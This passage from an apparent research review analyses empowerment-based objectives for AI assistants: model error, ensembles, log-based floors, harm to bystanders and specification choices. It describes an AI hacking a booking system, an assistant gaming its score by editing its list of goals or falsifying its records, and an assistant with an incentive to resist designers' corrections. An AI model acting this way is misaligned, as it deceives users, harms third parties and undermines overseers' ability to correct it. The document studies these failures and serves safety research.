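An assistant that learns its world model from sensor data can mistake a person's influence over a reading for influence over what the reading is supposed to show. Suppose a thermostat has four settings and displays the chosen one, but isn't connected to the boiler. The person has 2 bits of influence over the display and none over the temperature. If the assistant receives only the display's signal, it reports 2 bits. It could raise this figure by installing more unconnected thermostats, which would still give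 the person no influence over the temperature.

The original definition of empowerment makes this harder to notice because its channel ends at the agent's own sensor. Applied to a person, it would count a convincing display of a warm room as much as a room that is actually warm.

Asking the person is only a partial check, since people also rely on what they can see. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI system hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and approves.

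### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

A common defence against model error is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. Disagreement between the models can serve as a warning, as with the decoders earlier, and averaging their scores reduces the selection error. If five models have independent errors, averaging reduces the overestimate in the top score among 100 equally good plans from 1.25 bits to 0.56.

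But the models, like those decoders, can make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the figure is 0.97 bits, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.89. In the Welsh orders example, every model in the ensemble could make the same mistake and return zero.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the Recurrent State Space Model, a widely used design that compresses images into an internal code and predicts future codes. On four simulated control tasks, disagreement among five predictors reliably indicated uncertainty about the next step, but not the error that builds up over a long imagined sequence.

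This seems to happen because imagined sequences drift towards familiar situations. When a model that predicts joint angles and speeds starts from an unfamiliar state, its predictions typically become unstable and the ensemble disagrees. In the image-based models, the imagined sequence instead moved into regions that were common in training, where the predictors agreed even though the real system would have been somewhere else. Berger and colleagues also found that the models can overestimate returns when these familiar regions have high rewards. They treat their maps of the drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

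The same drift could affect an assistant that is considering taking someone into an unfamiliar building. After a few imagined steps, its model might show an ordinary office with several open doors. The predictors might then all give similarly high counts of the person's options, even if the real building is a locked stairwell.

A pessimistic assistant uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble, or subtracts a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. Suppose five models give one plan scores between 2.9 and 3.1 bits, and give another plan 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 bits. The second plan has the higher average, 3.6 bits, but an assistant that uses the lowest estimate picks the first.

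Using the lowest estimate across several models protects a person from plans whose benefits may not be real, but it can also make real losses look small. Suppose a person has 2 bits of options without a fire exit, and the exit adds nothing in three models but 1 bit in two others. The lowest estimate is 2 bits whether the exit is open or blocked, so a pessimistic assistant would see no harm in blocking it. The assistant should instead calculate the change within each model and use the worst result, a loss of 1 bit. With enough models, however, almost any action will appear harmful in at least one, and the assistant may do nothing.

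Setting the level of caution is difficult in ordinary robotics too. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether the data support imagined experience before a policy learns from it. A check that is too strict throws away useful experience, while one that is too loose admits states the model cannot predict. The survey adds that passing the check doesn't show that the policy will do better in reality. Robotics researchers can adjust the threshold by counting how many tasks the robot completes, but there is no equivalent score for how many options a person has.

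### Choosing less greedily

Soft maximisation, in which the assistant tends to choose higher-scoring plans but doesn't always choose the highest, also reduces the selection error. In the example with 100 plans, an assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ picks a plan whose score is too high by roughly 0.7 bits on average, compared with 1.25 bits for one that always picks the highest-scoring plan.

It gives little protection against one large mistake. Suppose an action is really 1 bit worse than the only alternative, but a modelling error makes it look 1 bit better. With $\beta_r = 5$, the assistant still takes the action 97% of the time. Lowering $\beta_r$ would make it take the action less often, but it would also make more bad choices when its model is right.

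The right softness also depends on how far apart the scores are. Kobayashi notes that the scale of empowerment can vary a lot from state to state, which makes a fixed setting hard to choose, so his robot divides each score by the average score of the candidate actions. This works for exploration, but in an assistant it would make the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 bits count as much as that between 1 and 2 bits.

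### Testing the model by intervening

A more direct remedy is to change something and see whether the model predicted the result. To distinguish a button that works 90% of the time from one that works 60% of the time, someone could press it 20 times and choose 90% if it works at least 16 times. This test gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time, whichever rate is the true one.

Intervening can also reveal errors that more logs would not. Turning the thermostat and reading a separate thermometer would show that the boiler is disconnected. Asking a colleague to carry out a randomly chosen Welsh order would show that the orders have an effect. Asking the phone's owner to find a setting would show what they know.

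*Rollback* comes close to such a test, because its robots try out in reality what they learned in the model. But it does this to improve the robots' policy, not to check a count of someone's options. For an assistant, many of the important tests are impractical, such as starting a fire to see whether a person would find the exit, or issuing an eviction notice to see whether a tenant would find a lawyer. An assistant can check whether the exit is unlocked, or run a drill, but a drill is only partial evidence of what people will do in an emergency.

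### A floor from interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that does without the assistant's world model. It divides a log into windows, each covering one attempt at a goal. Let $P$ be the share of windows in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing, $N$ the number of possible goals, and $K$ the average number of those goals that a window satisfies, whether or not the person intended it. Then $K/N$ is the chance that a window satisfies a goal picked at random. If each goal is equally likely, goal revelation is at least

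$$d = P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

Suppose there are four rooms, and people enter exactly one in each window. If they enter the room they wanted 90% of the time, the formula gives $0.9\log_2 3.6 + 0.1\log_2 0.133$, or about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If they entered the room they wanted only 25% of the time, as they would by chance, the result would be zero.

For each window, the formula records only whether the person attained their goal. Discarding the rest of the information can only lower the total, so the result is a valid floor. Unlike the earlier floor based on individual power, this one allows goals to overlap and uses what people did instead of what a human model predicts. Since goal revelation cannot exceed closed-loop empowerment, the result is also a floor on the person's true influence.

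This can reveal when a model's estimate is too low. If the model estimates 0.5 bits over the same window and the log gives 1.37, the model is wrong. An estimate of 5 bits doesn't contradict the log, because the log gives only a lower bound. Comparing success rates can reveal an overestimate. A person's average capability cannot exceed the rate at which they attain their goals, so a model that calculates 0.9 when people succeed 60% of the time overestimates their capability.

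Someone still has to record which goal each person was pursuing and whether they attained it. The result also depends on the list of goals and on how the log is divided. A small log makes the result uncertain. If the 90% comes from 100 windows, the true rate could easily be 84%, which would lower the floor to 1.11 bits.

The formula can also give a high figure when people are doing badly. For the drinks machine with crossed wires, $P$ is 0 and $K/N$ is 0.45, since the machine still delivers one of the two drinks 90% of the time. The floor is 0.86 bits, more than the 0.65 bits for the same machine wired correctly. Anyone using the floor to monitor people's power therefore has to check that $P$ is above chance.

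A less obvious failure occurs when people give up. Suppose an assistant locks three of the four rooms, and after a while everyone asks only for the fourth. Every attempt in the log now succeeds, so a simple calculation that assumes all four goals are equally likely gives the full 2 bits, although nobody has a choice any more. The success rate alone doesn't show that this assumption is now false. A careful monitor would calculate a separate success rate for each goal and flag any goal that people stop pursuing.

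Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want developers to use the floor only as a monitor, not as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained to raise the floor could help people attain their goals, but it could also persuade them to pursue easier ones. If it kept the records itself, it could wait until a person entered a room and then record that room as the one they had wanted.

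## Does the specification problem return?

Even if an assistant's world model predicts everything correctly, someone still has to decide whose options the assistant counts, which outcomes count as different and how far ahead to look. A designer who leaves a person or a goal out of the measure makes the same kind of mistake as one who leaves a vase out of a reward function. An assistant that doesn't infer goals avoids one source of error. But individual power, the measure that takes most account of goals, needs a model of how people pursue them, and so does goal inference.

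### Six choices

To turn a person's options into a number, someone has to settle:

- who counts as a person, and how much each person counts;
- what counts as that person's action;
- which outcomes count as different;
- the horizon;
- the goal family, if the measure uses goals;
- the human model, if the measure depends on what the person would do.

Accurate predictions don't settle these questions. Suppose a child buys a game on a parent's phone. Even a world model that predicted the purchase exactly might not tell us whether it counts as the parent's action. If it does, the parent's influence includes everything the child might buy.

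The table shows how the main methods made these choices in their experiments.

| Method | Who counts | Actions | Different outcomes | Horizon | Goal family | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment in a maze | By hand: the agent itself | By hand | By hand: cells | By hand | Ignored | Ignored |
| AvE | By hand: one user | By hand | By hand: final states | By hand | Ignored | By hand: random actions |
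| AUP in SafeLife | By hand: the AI agent | By hand | Learned, through the goal | By hand | Learned: one goal | Ignored |
| ESR | By hand: one partner | By hand | Learned | By hand | Ignored | Ignored: uses observed behaviour |
| Empower | By hand: the programmer | By hand: tokens | By hand: exact text | By hand: one step | Ignored | Learned: a language model |
| Individual power | By hand: one person | By hand | By hand, through the goals | By hand | By hand: every open cell | Rule by hand, behaviour learned in simulation |

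The researchers always chose the people, the actions and the horizon by hand. These choices are fairly obvious in a maze or a video game, but they can matter even there. For example, AvE made different mistakes when Franzmeyer and colleagues changed its horizon.

Ignoring a choice means accepting a default. A measure without a goal family weights every distinguishable outcome equally, so a board of useless switches can score higher than four doors. Exact empowerment has no human model, so it assumes that a person can find and carry out any sequence of actions.

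### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of these experiments involved only one person, so the researchers didn't have to decide who else counted. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant learns to help the user, and its reward doesn't measure how the bystander does.

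The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. On each layout they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although their appendix indicates that this assistant observes the goal directly. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence with each trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

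| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 27% to 56% range that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite from this work is therefore correct for assistants that maximise empowerment. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 27% to 96%, which covers both objectives. The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable kinds of assistant.

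These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. The paper counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with small, random effects on the bystander would produce a rate of about 50%. The layouts also make a loss more likely, because the program that generates them puts boxes next to the user and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The 96% is clear evidence of a systematic effect. The empowerment figures mainly show that harm is possible and depends on what the assistant can do.

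One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had nothing to gain by moving the box. Assistants that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants maximising empowerment had less reason to do this because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, a simple assumption about the bystander's behaviour strongly affected how the assistant treated them.

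The researchers also made choices in how they calculated influence. Their formula depends on the assistant's policy, but in their algorithm for estimating it, everyone moves at random after the person's first action. The outcome is the person's own position three steps later, so a bystander who could move a valuable object but not walk anywhere would score zero.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that helped only the user had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of these. With the joint objective, the bystander's influence rose in 52% of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. An earlier version of the appendix reports nearly the reverse, with an increase in 51 layouts and no increase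 in 55. It puts the average increase at about 2% above the level with a random assistant. Compared with the user-only objective, the joint objective gave the bystander significantly more reward and the user significantly less, but the paper doesn't report how much less.

A sum is only one way to weigh two people. Suppose an assistant can choose among three plans:

| Plan | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum | Heitzig and Potham's total ($\xi = 1$) |
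|---|---|---|---|---|
| User first | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.04 |
| Compromise | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.27 |
| Equal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.50 |

Assistants with the same perfect world model can still choose differently. One that counts only the user picks "user first", one that maximises the sum picks "compromise", and one that uses Heitzig and Potham's formula picks "equal". An axiom behind that last formula makes everyone interchangeable, so the person who bought the assistant counts no more than a passer-by. Some buyers would object to this, although any other rule would draw objections from some passers-by.

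The list of people is also open to dispute. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts problems in very large applications over who counts as human. It also mentions measuring the power of groups, since people can attain some things together that none could attain alone.

### What a capable system would already know

The AvE and ESR papers claim only that an assistant avoids a major source of error if it doesn't have to guess the person's goal. Their experiments support this in small worlds.

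Some defenders of empowerment go further and argue that a capable AI system will have the necessary models anyway. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more influence, so an AI that plans for itself will learn to estimate its own influence. It will also learn to model people, because it couldn't predict much of the world otherwise. On this view, a designer would only have to apply the estimate to people instead of to the AI. Differences in what people value would matter little over a long period, because people with different aims all benefit from health, knowledge and resources.

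Critics reply that most of the original difficulty is in modelling human irrationality, because the AI has to predict which plans a person would think of, understand and carry out without giving up.

A system that knows people well enough to predict which options they could use probably also knows a lot about what they want. Anyone who assumes that capable systems will have this knowledge therefore has less reason to avoid goal inference.

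The measure also has to use the world model's knowledge correctly. A person usually controls their own bank account, so a system could treat either their body or the account as the source of their actions and make nearly the same predictions. If a thief gets the password, a system that follows the account will count the thief's purchases as the victim's influence, even if its world model correctly represents the theft. Someone still has to make sure that the measure follows the victim.

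### What predictions can test

The strongest defence of counting options is that we can test a model of how the world works by checking its predictions, but we can't test a claim about what someone wants in the same way. Pressing a button repeatedly shows how often it works. But if someone turns the heating down, they may prefer a cold room or they may have turned the dial the wrong way, and both explanations predict the same action.

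*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the reasonable ones. Two such explanations are that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they got, and that they consistently choose the opposite of what they want.

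The $\beta$ rule gives a small example of the problem. Suppose someone can press a button for tea or one for coffee, and presses tea 90% of the time. Under the rule,

$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the person values tea than coffee. The observations determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, which is about 2.2. However long the log is, all of these explanations fit it equally well:

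| $\beta$ | $\Delta$ | Predicted share of tea | Chance of choosing correctly when the right drink is worth 1 more | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 90% | Almost 100% | 1.00 |
| −2.2 | −1 | 90% | 10% | −5.64 |

The last column uses $\zeta = 2$ and counts tea and coffee as the two possible goals. The assistant never has to decide which drink the person prefers, but its measure of their power still depends on whether it thinks they choose accurately, barely care or consistently choose the drink they don't want. With reliable buttons, the person's empowerment is 1 bit in every row.

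Computing individual power therefore requires the planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's pair, but not the reward function. The model of the human may still be false, which is one of the problems Du and colleagues found with goal inference.

An assistant can sometimes get around the ambiguity by giving the person a goal. If it asks them to get coffee and they press the right button in 18 of 20 attempts, that practically rules out the second and third rows of the table. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what behaviour alone can show, because the test also relies on the assumption that the person was trying to do what they had agreed to do. That assumption is reasonable for simple, harmless tasks, so an assistant can test part of its human model as well.

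### Goals a person has never pursued

This test is less useful for the goals that matter most. An assistant can't stage a real eviction, and a mock hearing wouldn't show whether a tenant would open the letter or give up after a first refusal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that these capabilities can't be obtained from logs, because the capabilities depend on how people would pursue goals they may not have. Their guarantees therefore apply to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

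Heitzig and Potham expect the structure of the world model and general statistics about people to be enough. In their example of a human model, only the parts about habits and expectations depend on knowing what things mean to people, and they think language models already understand the social norms involved. They point out that some alternatives, such as asking an AI to respect people's values or a list of basic freedoms, would require a deeper understanding of meaning. This is a reasonable argument for starting with their approach, but it is still a hypothesis, which they acknowledge by calling for independent red-teaming.

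Statistics about other people are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that 100 tenants receive eviction notices, 20 contest them and 15 of those keep their flats. If only those 20 wanted to stay, then people who want to stay succeed 75% of the time. If all 100 wanted to stay, but 80 were too confused or frightened to act, the success rate is 15%. With $\zeta = 2$, the goal of staying adds 0.56 to the effective number of goals in the first case and 0.02 in the second. An assistant deciding whether to protect access to a free lawyer would calculate a potential loss 25 times as large in the first case, although the records are identical.

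More court records of this kind wouldn't settle the matter. Interviews with the 80 might, if they answered honestly and understood their own reasons. Even then, the assistant would have to judge whether this tenant resembles those who went to court.

A designer can avoid these questions by dropping the human model, but then potential empowerment counts every legal manoeuvre a perfect lawyer could find, while effective empowerment counts only those the tenant has tried.

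### An assistant that writes its own list of goals

The goal family creates a further problem if the assistant has any control over it. Suppose that the list for one person contains getting a cup of tea, seeing a doctor and keeping their flat, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\zeta = 2$ the effective number of goals is

$$0.81 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.10,$$

or 0.14 bits of individual power. If the assistant replaces the one tea goal with 16 varieties of tea, each just as easy to get, the number rises to 13.25, or 3.73 bits. The person's life hasn't changed.

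The longer list also changes what the assistant does. Suppose a plan would guarantee that the doctor is available but reduce the capability for tea from 0.9 to 0.8. With a single tea goal, the plan raises the score from 0.14 bits to 0.75, so the assistant carries it out. With 16 varieties, the plan would lower the score from 3.73 bits to 3.50, so the assistant rejects it.

Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, adding a goal never lowers the score, and adding any goal with a chance of success raises it. An assistant that can edit the list of goals can therefore raise the score by splitting easy goals into many versions or adding very broad ones, such as being somewhere indoors. Averaging over the goals would remove this incentive, but the assistant could then raise the average by deleting goals that people find hard to attain.

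An assistant might affect the list without editing it. If a language model produces the list from what people talk about, an assistant that talks to many people can influence which goals appear in the next version. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as training favours behaviour that is followed by higher scores.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that a separate list of goals can be misspecified or manipulated, partly because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state in the world model a goal, which leaves no separate list to tamper with. If the assistant also learns its world model only by predicting, it has no direct incentive to add states that raise the score. But the model's level of detail then determines the weights, as it did for the study and the garden.

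Another possible safeguard is to score every plan, including plans that would change the list, with the list in force when the assistant decides. The assistant then gains nothing by lengthening the list, but it has a reason to resist corrections. In the tea example, suppose the designers notice the 16 varieties and want to merge them. After the correction, the assistant would carry out the plan that helps with the doctor. The current list scores that plan 0.23 bits lower than leaving things alone, so by its current measure the assistant does better if it prevents the correction. A system with a badly written reward function can have the same incentive.

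Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goal family. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and "an architectural repair", but don't describe the repair. The simplest precaution is to have people outside the system write the list of goals and control any changes to it. This prevents the assistant from choosing convenient goals, but those people still face a specification problem.

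### The same problem, a smaller one or a different one

Whether the specification problem returns depends on which measure the assistant uses. To infer a person's goal, an assistant needs a world model, a list of candidate goals, a human model and a judgement about which goal the person has now. To estimate individual power, it needs all of these except the judgement. The human model is the strongest reason to call this the same problem, because the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified can make the estimated power badly wrong even though the assistant never guesses the goal.

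Still, the problem is smaller for an assistant that protects every goal a person might have, because it doesn't have to identify the current one. Even an observer who knows exactly how a person would pursue each goal may be unable to tell which goal the person has. If 100 goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person reveals at most 1 bit about the goal. In the random worlds that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, with five goals and a perfectly rational person, at least two goals led to the same action in 33% of states.

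Mistakes in the list of goals may also do less damage when an assistant uses individual power than when it infers goals. If the true goal is missing, an assistant that infers goals may work hard towards a wrong one. An assistant that uses individual power leaves the missing goal out of its sum, but may still protect it by accident, because many goals depend on the same money, health and freedom of movement. This is less likely when the missing goal conflicts with the others. For example, the assistant could keep arranging visitors, deliveries and classes for someone who mainly wants to be left alone, because each makes some listed goal easier to attain.

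Empowerment in its original form needs no goals and no human model, so the theorem about preferences and irrationality doesn't apply to it. Its designers instead have to choose which people, actions and outcomes to count, and how many steps ahead to look (the horizon). Some of these choices are easier to inspect than a reward function, because anyone can read that the horizon is three steps. But the designers couldn't learn from a failed prediction that three was the wrong number, or that the assistant should have counted the bystander.

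Designers can also combine the approaches. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the assistant learns. The assistant protects a broad range of goals if the weights never change, but becomes an ordinary assistant that infers what the person wants if they change quickly. Someone would have to choose how quickly the weights change. In the tea example, the assistant could end up giving most of the weight to tea or to coffee, depending on which human model it started with.
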